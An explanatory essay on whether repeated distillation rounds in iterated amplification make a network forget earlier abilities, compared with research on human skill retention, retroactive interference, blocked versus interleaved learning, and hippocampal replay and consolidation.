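# Forgetting across repeated distillation rounds, compared with human retention of knowledge and skill

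## Why must each distillation round keep what earlier rounds learned?

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model on tasks that are too hard for people to demonstrate or judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method and tests it on five small algorithmic problems. Each round has two steps. In amplification, the model gets help that lets it answer better than it could alone. In distillation, it learns to give those better answers without the help. The next round starts from the trained model.

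Iterated amplification trains one network repeatedly, and each round uses abilities learned in earlier rounds to produce new training data. If the network loses those abilities, the training data gets worse too. This is a risk because a neural network that trains on something new can lose much of what it learned earlier. Researchers call a sharp loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

### Two rounds of a small problem

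The method is meant for tasks that lack a good training signal. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but human judgments of a design for a city's transit system may be poor, and data on how it performed arrive a decade late. Christiano and colleagues therefore let a human expert, H, work with several copies of the current model, X, in a combination called Amplify(X). H takes a question, asks the copies subquestions, and uses their replies to compose an answer. X then learns, by ordinary supervised training, to predict this answer, called the amplified target, from the question.

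The scheme never uses an outside score, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H combines the pieces. H and the copies together must do better than a single copy, but even a ten percent improvement would give X something to learn.

One of the five problems shows the loop well. A permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 8 sends each number to a number, never two to the same place. Suppose σ sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 back to 1, while 4, 6 and 8 go round in a circle of their own. The question is where a number ends up after k applications of σ, written σᵏ(x). H, whose part a short hand-written program played in the experiments, knows one trick, which is to halve k:

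σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), and for odd powers σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

H can also look up a single step, σ(x), and always gets the right value.

In the first round X has not been trained yet, so H works alone. To find σ²(1), H looks up σ(1) = 3 and then σ(3) = 5, and answers 5. Cubes take one more lookup. X trains on many such questions, each with a new permutation, until it can square or cube any given permutation in one step.

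In the second round H asks for more. For σ⁴(1), H asks X for σ²(1) and gets 5, asks for σ²(5) and gets 7, and answers 7. For σ⁶(1), H asks for σ³(1), which is 2, then for σ³(2), which is 3. X trains on these answers and can now do powers 4 to 7 directly. The round after that reaches powers 8 to 15 with two calls to what X has just learned, and five rounds reach 63, the highest power in the experiments. (The real training ran continuously and mixed small and large powers throughout. The rounds are a tidy way of describing a process in which X mastered the low powers first.)

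The second round adds the pair "σ⁴(1), 7" to the training data, but not the intermediate 5 or the fact that H halved the exponent. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training", and that X may end up solving the problem in a quite different way. H can't make up for a poor X with a reasonable amount of work, because halving saves work only when X can answer σ³¹ in one step. If H had to carry the halving all the way down without a trained model, σ⁶³ would take 63 lookups, as many as stepping through the permutation by hand.

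The understanding gained in earlier rounds has to be stored in the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. H keeps no record of earlier rounds and sees only small parts of the material at a time. In these experiments each copy of X reads the whole permutation, but no copy sees the transcripts of earlier rounds. An engineer can save the old weights on a disk, but the model that helps H in the next round runs on the new ones.

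The idealized theory of the method does not cover forgetting. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes the limit towards which the loop should tend as an enormous tree of humans consulting one another, called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"). Hubinger notes that the loop reaches this limit only with a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take unlimited data, model size and training time. Such a predictor would have forgotten nothing, but real training does not guarantee that a model keeps what it learned in earlier rounds.

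### Can short-lived workers build deep understanding?

Many versions of the proposal give each human worker very little time. *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*, by Ought, a research organization that studied how to divide up reasoning, assumes that each worker has about 15 minutes and the same background knowledge as the others. Some ideas may take longer than that to understand, however many workers there are.

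In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) illustrated the worry with imaginary agents who each run for at most one day. They start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them, working in sequence, could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that requires calculus to understand. The only way he could see was for the agents to pass symbols around like parts of a machine that none of them understands. Their good intentions would then have no influence over what the machine does.

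One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pictured a scientist who needs a week to digest everything that has happened so far and then vanishes, leaving the next scientist to spend a week doing the same. Another thought that 100,000 scientists with a week each might well match one scientist with a year, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one with a week. On this view, a worker needs some minimum amount of time to take in enough of the earlier progress to add to it.

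In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu raised a similar question about talent, asking whether step-by-step verbal reasoning could reproduce the intuitions of Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician whose results seemed to come to him whole. Zhu granted that such reasoning can check Ramanujan's results but saw no reason to think it could have found them. Hubinger lists this possible limitation among the ways the method could fail to be competitive.

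The tightest form of the argument is one that Christiano, in the exchange with Yudkowsky, credits to Wei Dai. A person may have learned a skill that now exists only in the wiring of their brain and is triggered only by inputs like those they practised on. If the task is cut into small pieces, no piece will trigger the skill. Christiano accepted this argument but thought it tolerable that amplification would have to relearn such a skill from scratch, as long as the system can learn from data as it comes in.

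Forgetting matters so much here because the natural reply to the short-context objection depends on X keeping what it has learned. Each worker is short-lived, but X persists, so a worker on day one thousand consults a model trained on the answers from all the earlier days. X can now give in a single answer what once took a whole tree of workers, without any worker having to spend a week studying first.

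Nobody in these discussions quite gives the distillation reply as an answer to the objection. Christiano's direct answer was to spread what the system knows across many agents, and Christiano called it an open question whether that works. The closest anyone comes to the distillation reply is a remark about training speed, that only a few workers in the tree ever run at one time and "the rest are distilled into the neural network". Christiano also said the role of intuition is to quickly reach conclusions that formal reasoning would reach slowly, and considered this a case where amplification works well. Together, these two remarks imply the reply.

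The reply explains how effort can accumulate, which the picture of the endlessly digesting scientist leaves out. It does not explain where a hard idea first comes from, because distillation can store only what H and the copies have already produced. X did not learn σ⁴ until somebody had worked it out. Yudkowsky's point about good intentions also still stands, since a worker may consult a model without understanding the knowledge stored in it. The reply also depends on the store being reliable. If round fifty erodes what round ten added, the worker on day one thousand is much closer to Yudkowsky's one-day agent than the reply implies.

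### The same loop with a prompt as the helper

Experiments on repeated distillation now mostly use a simpler kind of help: a piece of text. A language model often does better with a worked example, a document or a set of instructions in front of it. Context distillation trains the model to behave without that text as it does with it. Write c for the text, q for a question, p_T for the teacher's probabilities over answers and p_θ for the student's, where θ stands for the student's weights. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

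L(θ) = average over q of KL( p_T(· | c, q) ‖ p_θ(· | q) ).

Only the teacher receives c. The teacher and student usually start as the same network, and the teacher's weights stay fixed during the round.

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over the possible answers y.

The divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the teacher, of the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the teacher gives "yes" 80 percent and "no" 20 percent, while the student gives each 50 percent, the divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. Swapping the teacher and student gives about 0.22, so the order matters. For a language model, we calculate the divergence at each word or word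 fragment and add up the results over the answer.

This form is appealing mostly for practical reasons. It needs neither a human nor a program that can split up questions. It gives the student the teacher's whole spread of probabilities at each word, which is far more to learn from than one final answer. It also makes progress easy to measure, because comparing performance with and without c shows how much of the benefit of c has reached the weights.

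Christiano and colleagues come close to it in their transit example, where a final copy of X answers after reading the subanswers. They point out that this copy will do better than one that has not read them. If c is the subanswers, the loss above trains the copy that has not read them to match the one that has. But Amplify(X) grows stronger automatically as X improves, whereas a fixed text stays the same, so an experimenter who wants a second round has to supply a new c.

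The loss measures the student only on the current round's mix of questions, called the question distribution. The student can therefore reach zero loss while forgetting an ability that took a lot of work to train in an earlier round.

### Putting a number on forgetting

Forgetting, in this setting, is a fall in performance on something the model could do after an earlier round. One standard measure takes the model's best earlier score on a task and subtracts its present score:

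forgetting on task j after round r = (best score on j in any round before r) − (score on j after round r).

The test questions have to stay the same from round to round. In this invented example with the permutation problem, each round trains only on its own powers. Scores are in percent correct.

| | Powers 2–3 | Powers 4–7 | Powers 8–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 96 | – | – |
| After round 2 | 98 | 91 | – |
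| After round 3 | 88 | 80 | 82 |

After round 3, forgetting is 98 − 88 = 10 points on the lowest powers and 91 − 80 = 11 on the middle ones, an average of 10.5. The highest powers have no earlier score, so they do not count yet. Using the best earlier score instead of the score just after learning matters for the lowest powers, because they improved in round 2 and round 3 erased that improvement too.

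An eleven-point drop in accuracy on the middle powers causes a larger drop in correct targets for the highest band, because H needs two correct answers about the middle powers for each target. If the two calls fail independently, a model that scores 91 percent gives correct targets about 83 percent of the time, and a model that scores 80 percent does so only 64 percent of the time. Anyone who practised powers 8 to 15 again after round 3 would therefore be using much less accurate targets than before. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this dependence, with Amplify(X) at each level slightly less accurate than X at the level below.

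People, unlike the network in the table, seem to keep old skills when they learn new ones. A pupil who moves on to algebra can still add, and a pianist who takes up the cello does not expect to forget how to play the piano. If that impression is right, something in human learning protects old skills, and it would be worth knowing whether a training method could do the same. But the comparison may be unfair, because the pupil adds numbers every day while doing algebra, and the network never saw another square or cube after round 1. People also forget, and many adults who once passed a French exam could not pass it now.

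## How well do people keep old skills while learning new ones?

People keep some of what they learn for half a century and lose other things within a year. How long they keep something depends greatly on how well they learned it and whether they go on using it.

### How practice builds a skill

Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge, knowing that something is so, from procedural knowledge, knowing how to do something. A novice cook may know every step of a recipe and still cook it badly when rushed. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) uses this example to show that a skill requires facts but usually more than facts. Psychologists call the change from following remembered steps to simply doing the task proceduralization.

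In Paul Fitts and Michael Posner's 1967 framework, a learner first works out the rules with effort, then applies them with few errors, and finally reaches an autonomous phase in which the task needs little attention. Part of the gain comes from chunking, or joining several small steps into one unit. A beginner typing "the" looks for each letter in turn, while a practised typist types the whole word as one movement.

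Speed improves along a fairly regular curve known as the power law of practice:

T(N) = T(1) · N⁻ᵇ

Here T(N) is the time a person takes on the Nth attempt, and b is a constant that depends on the task. If b is 0.3, a task that takes 60 seconds on the first attempt takes about 30 seconds on the tenth, 15 on the hundredth and 7.5 on the thousandth. Nobody has found an equally general law for accuracy.

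Distillation makes a similar change when X learns to give in one step an answer that H needed several steps to reach. In people, though, the new skill often exercises the old one. Algebra students, for example, practise arithmetic when they solve 3x + 7 = 22 by subtracting and then dividing. This protects only the old skills that the new one uses. A pianist who takes up the cello keeps reading music but stops practising the movements of the piano.

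### What survives years without use

*Semantic memory content in permastore* (Bahrick, 1984) gives striking evidence that knowledge can last. Bahrick tested the reading, vocabulary and grammar of 733 people who had learned Spanish at school, some recently and some as long as fifty years before. They also reported their courses and grades, and how much Spanish they had read, written, spoken or heard since. Because the forgetting curve comes from comparing different people, Bahrick used a statistical model to adjust for how well each of them had originally learned Spanish.

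People's knowledge of Spanish fell steeply for the first three to six years after they stopped studying it, then stayed level for up to thirty years before a final decline. Old age may explain some of that last drop. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope make this point about a similar study of names and faces, in which the people tested after 47 years were in their late sixties. Bahrick called the knowledge that lasts the "permastore". He estimated that people either lost a given piece of Spanish within six years or kept it for more than 25. Those who had studied more and earned better grades had more in the permastore.

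Most of these people had used Spanish so little that Bahrick found no significant effect of use. This counts against the idea that people keep only what they continue to practise. It doesn't show that people retain Spanish without any exposure, because they can't report every menu, song and street name on a questionnaire. People in studies of lifelong retention probably kept encountering some of the material, at least in passing, while the network in the permutation example had no such reminders.

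Results for skills are less encouraging. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues published a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 189 results from 53 articles. Each result compared performance before and after a period without practice. The researchers expressed the loss in standard deviations, a measure of how much trainees differ from one another. An average trainee who lost one standard deviation would fall to a level that only 16 percent of trainees were below when training ended.

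As Tatel reports their results, people lost almost nothing within a day and about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. Some kinds of task held up better than others:

| Larger average loss | Smaller average loss |
|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks: 1.15 | Physical tasks: 0.75 |
| Tasks scored on accuracy: 1.02 | Tasks scored on speed: 0.33 |
| Continuous tasks: 1.04 | Tasks with a fixed beginning and end: 0.71 |
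| Artificial laboratory tasks: 0.98 | Natural tasks: 0.93 |

Studies disagree about whether people retain continuous tasks, such as keeping a sight on a moving target, better than fixed sequences, such as taking a rifle apart. Earlier reviewers had concluded that they do. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, but suspected this was because most of their continuous tasks were also cognitive ones. A later meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (2013) again found that people retained continuous tasks slightly better.

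A more serious weakness is that half of the 1998 results came from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year. Tatel therefore collected a much larger set of results, limited to skills with a physical component. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports. Losses grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. People who did not use a skill lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about thirteen months. Results varied widely between studies, and in Tatel's dissertation the length of the gap explained only about 14 percent of the variation in accuracy.

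A trained skill can be half lost in seven months, while school Spanish lasts for decades. The amount of training is probably one reason. Bahrick's subjects had taken whole courses, whereas Tatel notes that most people finish training well before they reach the autonomous phase. The length of the studies is another. Tatel fitted a straight line to gaps of up to two years, leaving out two much longer ones, and Bahrick's curve was also still falling at two years. We therefore can't tell from Tatel's line whether the loss levels off later.

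A poor score after a long gap can also understate how much someone remembers. A person who needed 40 attempts to learn a list and only 10 to relearn it has saved three quarters of the work, even if they could recall none of the list before relearning it. Psychologists call this savings, and networks can show it too. In some of the earliest studies, the experimenters were their own subjects. Swift, whose report appeared in 1906, practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained for 11 days. One of the typists in a 1913 study by Hill and colleagues went back to the typewriter after 25 years, and again after 50, when over eighty years old.

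Tatel summarizes these studies as showing that people started below their old level but regained it faster than they had first reached it. The samples were tiny, but the gaps before retesting were far longer than in almost any later study. Tatel also points out that people start relearning during the test itself, so a test with many attempts can make retention look better than it is.

Savings would help only partly with repeated distillation, because H needs a correct answer from X at the moment of asking and gives X no practice questions first. If someone noticed the loss, however, savings would let X recover with little retraining.

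### When new learning disturbs old

Time alone could explain the forgetting described so far. To test whether new learning also causes forgetting, experimenters have people learn one list of words and then a second, similar one. If learning the second list makes people remember the first less well, the effect is called retroactive interference. The encyclopedia article *Interference and Forgetting* describes a pivotal experiment of this type by Arthur Melton and J. M. Irwin (1940), in which people had to relearn the first list after learning the second.

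In a common version of the two-list experiment, both lists use the same cues. A person learns to answer "lamp" with "river", and later to answer it with "button". If they say "button" when tested, they may have forgotten "river" or may prefer the newer word. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood asked people to give both words. The longer people had practised the second list, the fewer words they could produce from the first, so they weren't just choosing the newer answer. Thirty years later McCloskey and Cohen gave a neural network the same kind of task and found catastrophic forgetting, a far more severe loss than people had shown.

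Recalling one thing can make it harder to recall another. In the standard experiment on retrieval-induced forgetting, people study pairs such as ANIMAL–CAT and ANIMAL–DOG, along with words from other categories. They then practise recalling some of the animals, such as CAT, from prompts like "ANIMAL–C", but do not practise others, such as DOG. On a later test, they do worse on DOG than on words from categories they did not practise, although they studied both equally often.

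Rowland, Bates and DeLosh (2014), in *On the reliability of retrieval-induced forgetting*, repeated the original 1994 experiment with 72 students and then with a more varied group recruited online, and found the effect both times. The effect is usually modest. *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition* reports an experiment in which 86 people recalled 69 percent of the words related to those they had practised and 78 percent of the unrelated words. The drop was about as large when the practice prompts had no correct answer, so trying to remember was enough to cause the forgetting.

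Psychologists disagree about what happens to the missing words. One theory is that the brain suppresses them because they compete with the word a person is trying to recall. Another is that they are intact but the practised words now come to mind first. In a third experiment, Rowland and colleagues tested people with new cues that had no link to the practised words, and the effect did not appear. That result fits the second theory better, but the 2026 review *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* describes the question as unsettled and reports some support for suppression from brain studies.

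The effect often fails to appear after a day's delay, or when people deliberately relate the items to one another as they learn them, and it can reverse when both conditions hold. According to *Examining the effect size and duration of retrieval-induced facilitation*, recalling part of a well-connected body of material can make the rest easier to recall a day later. Algebra and arithmetic are more closely connected than the animals in a list, so word-list experiments may exaggerate how much learning a new skill harms the older one it builds on.

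Movements can interfere with each other as well. In one type of experiment, a person moves a handle while a machine pushes the hand to one side. After the person has learned to compensate, the machine pushes in the opposite direction. *A model of human motor sequence learning explains facilitation and interference effects* simulates such learning in a network of artificial neurons. It cites experiments by Osu and colleagues in which people learned both directions when they had cues to tell them apart. In the simulation, short alternating sessions could produce a stable memory, while the same amount of practice in long blocks could leave the first movement open to interference from the second.

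### People and networks on the same task

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, found that training on one task at a time in long blocks can help people learn, even though it makes a neural network forget earlier tasks. About 200 adults played a gardening game in which they looked at pictures of trees and decided whether to plant each one. For example, leafy trees might thrive in the north garden, while only the number of branches mattered in the south garden. Players had to work out these rules from the points they won or lost.

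All the players had 200 training trials in each garden, but in different orders. One group finished all 200 trials in one garden before moving to the other. Another group's trials switched between the gardens at random. The final test used new trees, mixed the gardens at random and gave no feedback. The group that had trained in two long blocks did better by about half a standard deviation, even though the random mixing should have favoured the other group. Players who had trained on the mixture tended to blend the two rules into a single compromise.

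Flesch and colleagues then trained neural networks on the same pictures. The networks soon scored almost perfectly on both gardens when the two were mixed, but with long blocks their accuracy fell to chance after each change of garden. Their later layers had reorganized around whichever rule they were learning at the time.

The difference is large, but some of it comes from the players' lifelong familiarity with trees, which the networks lacked. When Flesch and colleagues first trained a network on unlabelled pictures to learn how trees vary, it forgot less afterwards, though it still forgot. The players who already tended to sort trees by leaves and branches gained most from the long blocks. A language model has also learned a great deal before its first distillation round, so a network that starts from nothing may be a poor guide to how much the language model will forget.

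The human advantage from long blocks also disappeared from the test scores when Flesch and colleagues changed the rules so that the right choice depended on a combination of leaves and branches that is hard to put into words. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes the same pattern in other studies, in which people learn better in blocks when a short rule covers the task and better from mixed practice when no such rule exists.

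Habibi, Senoussi and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of blocked versus interleaved training regimes and sleep*, had people sort insects in three ways. In one experiment with 89 people, the group that trained in blocks got 80 percent right towards the end of training, and the group that trained on a mixture got 67 percent. On the test that followed, the blocked group scored 75 percent and the mixed group 73 percent. In a second experiment with 103 people, where the insect appeared before the cue and the labels were meaningful, the blocked group kept its lead through a test the next day.

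The similarity of the tasks also matters. Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, taught people a spatial task and a conceptual task. When the two had a similar structure, teaching them in separate blocks helped and mixing them hurt, but only people who learned the conceptual task first benefited from the blocks. A neural network model reproduced these results.

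Networks can also be built to learn more like people. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) changed an ordinary network in two ways. They let the signal for the current task linger into the next trial, which blurs the tasks when they alternate. They also added a learning rule that strengthens links between units that are active together, so that each task comes to use its own part of the network. The new network learned the two tasks one after the other without forgetting, and did worse when they were mixed, as people do. Catastrophic forgetting is common in standard networks, but it can be avoided.

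All these tests came within a day or so of training, and they mostly measured whether people confuse two rules. A more direct test of forgetting is to teach task A, then task B, and then go back to A. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this with people and neural networks in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning* (2026), which reuses the task, describes how it works. A learner places each of six plants on a circular dial, once for summer and once for winter. The winter position is a fixed angle from the summer one, and that angle is the rule. Task B has new plants and may have a different angle. A learner who returns to A and places A's plants using B's angle shows interference.

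When the second task (B) was similar to the first (A), both people and networks got more help from A in learning B, but did worse when they returned to A. The networks had reused what they built for A, which made B quick to learn but overwrote part of A. Some people, whom Holton and colleagues call lumpers, carried more over to B and then had more interference. Others, called splitters, kept the tasks apart and learned B with less help from A. Networks showed the same two profiles, depending on whether training encouraged them to use overlapping or separate internal representations for the tasks.

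These results count against a general rule that people retain old skills and networks forget them. People seem better protected against the worst losses. Players who learned the gardens in two long blocks could still use both rules, while ordinary networks trained in the same order fell to chance on the first rule. But in Holton and colleagues' experiment, transfer to the new task came with interference with the old one, in people much as in networks.

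Successive rounds of amplification look more like the similar tasks in that experiment than the dissimilar ones, because a question about σ⁴ differs from a question about σ² only in the exponent. That similarity should help X learn the new powers quickly, but in the experiment, learning a more similar task also interfered more with the earlier one, in both people and networks.

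## Why does the brain not overwrite itself?

Complementary learning systems theory is the best-known explanation of why brains forget less than ordinary neural networks when they learn something new. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) argued in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* that the brain stores a new experience quickly in one system, then slowly integrates it into another that already holds knowledge from earlier experience.

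The fast system consists of the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, and the regions around it. The slow system is the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which does much of the processing for seeing, speaking and reasoning.

### What amnesia revealed

In 1953 a surgeon removed large parts of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to control his epilepsy. Molaison, known to researchers as HM, could no longer form lasting memories of events, and he also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation. His intelligence and older memories seemed normal. In some other severe cases, patients lose memories from the previous 15 years or more but keep their oldest ones.

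Memories therefore seem to depend on the hippocampus at first and less so later. In experiments, rats and monkeys that had lost the hippocampus remembered older events better than recent ones. In two of the rat studies, animals that lost it within a day of an experience later performed at chance, while animals that lost it after a longer delay did much better. McClelland and colleagues considered whether the brain might simply make two copies of each memory at the outset, a hippocampal one that fades fast and another that fades slowly. An animal without a hippocampus would then have only the slow-fading copy, so it should remember a recent event at least as well as an older one. Because the experiments found the reverse, the memory must have changed during the delay. Neuroscientists call this gradual change consolidation.

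McClelland and colleagues describe memory storage roughly as follows. An experience produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex, and the hippocampus receives a compressed version of that pattern. Few hippocampal neurons are active at any moment, and each responds to a particular combination of conditions, such as being in a certain place during a certain task. Two similar events therefore activate mostly different neurons, and storing one hardly disturbs the other. When part of the pattern recurs, the hippocampus fills in the rest and re-creates the original activity in the neocortex. Each time, the connections within the neocortex change a little, until it can produce the whole pattern without the hippocampus.

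McClelland and colleagues call the hippocampus "the teacher of the neocortical processing system", and it does resemble the teacher in distillation. But the hippocampus mostly supplies records of past events, whereas an amplified system works out new answers.

### Teaching a network about penguins

The neocortex could in principle learn each new fact immediately. McClelland and colleagues used a small simulated network, first built by David Rumelhart, to show what would go wrong if it did.

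The network learned facts about living things. Its input was a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and its output was every correct completion, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". After each example, the training procedure adjusted every connection slightly to reduce the error. The network went through the full set of facts 500 times.

The network had eight units between input and output, and their activity served as its internal description of each concept. After 25 passes these descriptions were still a jumble, with the oak's closer to the canary's than to the pine's. After 200 passes the plants had separated from the animals. By the end the two trees had similar descriptions, as did the two flowers, the two birds and the two fish. No one had specified these descriptions. They became similar when concepts required nearly the same answers, as the robin and the canary did.

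This overlap made the network good at guessing. The researchers added a sparrow and taught the network only what kind of thing a sparrow is, while continuing to show it the old facts. The network formed a description of the sparrow much like those of the other birds. It then correctly answered questions about what a sparrow can do and what it has, although it had never been trained on those answers.

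The researchers then taught the network about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. They did this in two ways, starting each time from the same trained network and using the same learning rate, which sets how large each weight change is. In focused training, they trained the network repeatedly on the penguin facts alone. In interleaved training, they added the penguin facts to the full set, which also included facts about robins, salmon and oaks.

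The network learned about the penguin much faster with focused training, but this damaged what it had learned before. It began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as things that swim and do not fly. Its answers about fish got slightly better, since a penguin can do everything a fish can, but its answers about birds got much worse. With interleaved training, the network needed far more presentations to learn about the penguin, but it retained the older facts almost completely.

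The overlap that helped with the sparrow causes this. The penguin starts with a birdlike description, so mostly the same connections produce "fly" for the penguin, where it is wrong, and for the robin, where it is right. Weakening them to correct the penguin therefore damages the answer for the robin. If a robin example follows soon afterwards, the error on it pushes the connections back. Over many such alternations, only changes that suit both birds last, and they gradually give the penguin its own description.

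A distillation round that trains only on new questions is focused training in this sense. The simulation is tiny, though, and the researchers picked the penguin because it contradicts what the network had already learned. The damage was also milder than in McCloskey and Cohen's word-list experiment, where the network lost nearly all of the first list before it got any of the second right.

Giving every fact its own connections could prevent the damage, but as Robert French pointed out in 1991, the network would lose much of its ability to generalize, because what it learns about robins would no longer carry over to sparrows. The main argument for two systems is that a single network has to compromise between quick storage without interference, which needs separate patterns, and generalization, which needs overlapping ones.

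### Why slow learning is not enough

McClelland and colleagues also gave a statistical reason for the neocortex to learn slowly. They used a simple rule for the connection between two units:

Δw = ε(a₁a₂ − w)

Here w is the strength of the connection, Δw is the change in it, a₁ and a₂ are the activities of the two units, and ε is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The connection should settle at the average value of a₁a₂ over everything the learner encounters. Slower learning, with a smaller ε, estimates that average more reliably. If ε is 1, each experience replaces everything before it. If ε is 0.1, w is about as reliable as a plain average of 19 independent experiences, and if ε is 0.01, an average of 199.

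The same rule also shows why the order of examples matters. After n experiences of a new kind in a row, those experiences make up a share of w equal to

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With a learning rate ε of 0.1, twenty penguins in a row account for 88 percent of the estimate. With ε at 0.01, they account for only 18 percent, but two hundred in a row account for 87 percent. A low learning rate delays the overwriting, but only further examples of other birds prevent it. McClelland and colleagues note that a network with many layers also needs small steps because changing one connection alters the effect of changing the others.

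In the simulation, the researchers showed the network the whole original set of examples again. A person gets old examples partly from the world, by continuing to see robins, for instance, and partly from memory, by reminiscing, by rehearsing on purpose and perhaps during sleep. The hippocampus makes this schedule possible by storing the memory of the penguin while the neocortex slowly learns it.

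The theory allows for a lot of forgetting. Hippocampal memories decay, and if one decays before the neocortex has learned its contents, the details are lost. The neocortex most easily learns what many experiences have in common, and McClelland and colleagues suggest that this is why old memories tend to keep the gist and lose the details.

### Facts that fit, and facts that are better left alone

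Dorothy Tse and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and memory consolidation*, found an exception to the 1995 account, which made neocortical learning sound slow in every case. They trained rats for weeks to associate six flavours of food with the places in an arena where more of each was buried. Once the rats knew the layout, the experimenters replaced two of the flavour-place pairs with new ones, which the rats learned in a single trial. When the experimenters destroyed the hippocampus two days after that trial, the rats still remembered the new pairs. The memories had become independent of the hippocampus within 48 hours, a process that seemed to take weeks or more in earlier animal experiments.

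Psychologists call an organized body of knowledge of this kind a schema. In response, McClelland returned to the Rumelhart network in 2013 and found that it could quickly learn about a new animal whose properties matched those of a familiar kind, with little harm to older knowledge. The penguin had disrupted older knowledge because it contradicted what the network had learned. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) revised the theory so that the speed of neocortical learning depends on how well new material fits existing knowledge. They also proposed that replay need not match real-life frequencies, since the hippocampus might favor rewarding or surprising events.

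This revision saves the theory but makes it harder to test than the simple claim that the neocortex learns slowly. To test whether the neocortex learns quickly when the material fits, researchers need a way to determine beforehand what fits. In the simulations, they can do this by calculating how much a new item would change the existing connections.

A different revision concerns which memories should move to the neocortex at all. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun and colleagues, 2023) models the neocortex as a "student" network and the hippocampus as a "notebook" that records individual examples. The student learns a rule linking inputs to outputs, but the examples also contain noise (variation that the rule does not explain). If the notebook replays a noisy example many times, the student eventually overfits, meaning that it learns the noise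 as well and its answers to new questions get worse.

Sun and colleagues compared the combined system with each half alone. Alone, the student can use each example only once, as it arrives, and the notebook can answer a new question only by finding the most similar old case. Combining them lets the student go over the same examples repeatedly, which helps a great deal when the examples are reliable but does harm when they are not. Sun and colleagues therefore propose that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as doing so improves generalization, and leaves the unpredictable remainder in the hippocampus. To follow this rule, the brain would need to estimate how predictable an experience is before seeing future cases. *Why the Brain Consolidates* (2026) describes a related idea called "predictive forgetting".

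The proposal may help with an old dispute over whether some memories depend on the hippocampus for life. Supporters of multiple trace theory hold that they do, and that the hippocampus lays down another trace each time a person recalls an event. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* presents a model of consolidation in which some memories transfer fully to later pathways and others only in part. If Sun and colleagues are right, this partial transfer is useful, and a memory that never leaves the hippocampus need not be a failure of consolidation.

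### What the sleeping brain replays

By 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton had direct evidence that the hippocampus repeats recent experience. They recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at once in rats. Neurons that fired together while a rat explored an enclosure tended to fire together again when it later slept somewhere else. This pattern was absent when the rat slept before exploring. The repetition came in bursts of about a tenth of a second, called sharp-wave ripples.

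That finding concerned new memories, but interleaving also requires old ones. Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for replay of both in *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay*. They recorded large groups of hippocampal neurons in mice, which sleep with their eyes open, and tracked pupil size. The pupils alternately shrank and widened during non-REM sleep, the part of sleep most closely linked to consolidation. Replay of recent experiences dominated while the pupils were small, and replay of older memories occurred mainly while they were large.

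Chang and colleagues then used light-controlled neurons to interrupt the ripples. Interrupting them in the small-pupil state left the mice unable to recall what they had just learned. *How the Brain Creates New Memories While Maintaining Old Ones*, a summary from the US National Institute of Mental Health, adds that this did not affect earlier learning. Interrupting the ripples in the large-pupil state had no effect on behaviour.

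These results strongly support half of the theory, that mice need to replay a new memory in order to keep it. They give much weaker support to the other half, that replaying old memories protects them from new ones, because the mice did just as well when the experimenters disturbed the state in which most old replay occurs. The old memories may already have been secure, or a longer disruption might have damaged them.

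Chang and colleagues present the separation into states as an alternative to the random interleaving of earlier theories, but the two may have similar effects. The states alternate on a timescale of about a minute, according to a passage of the paper that the news site Refractor quotes. By the arithmetic above, short alternating blocks average out almost as well as a random mixture if the connections change only slightly within each block. Whether they change that little in a minute of replay is not known.

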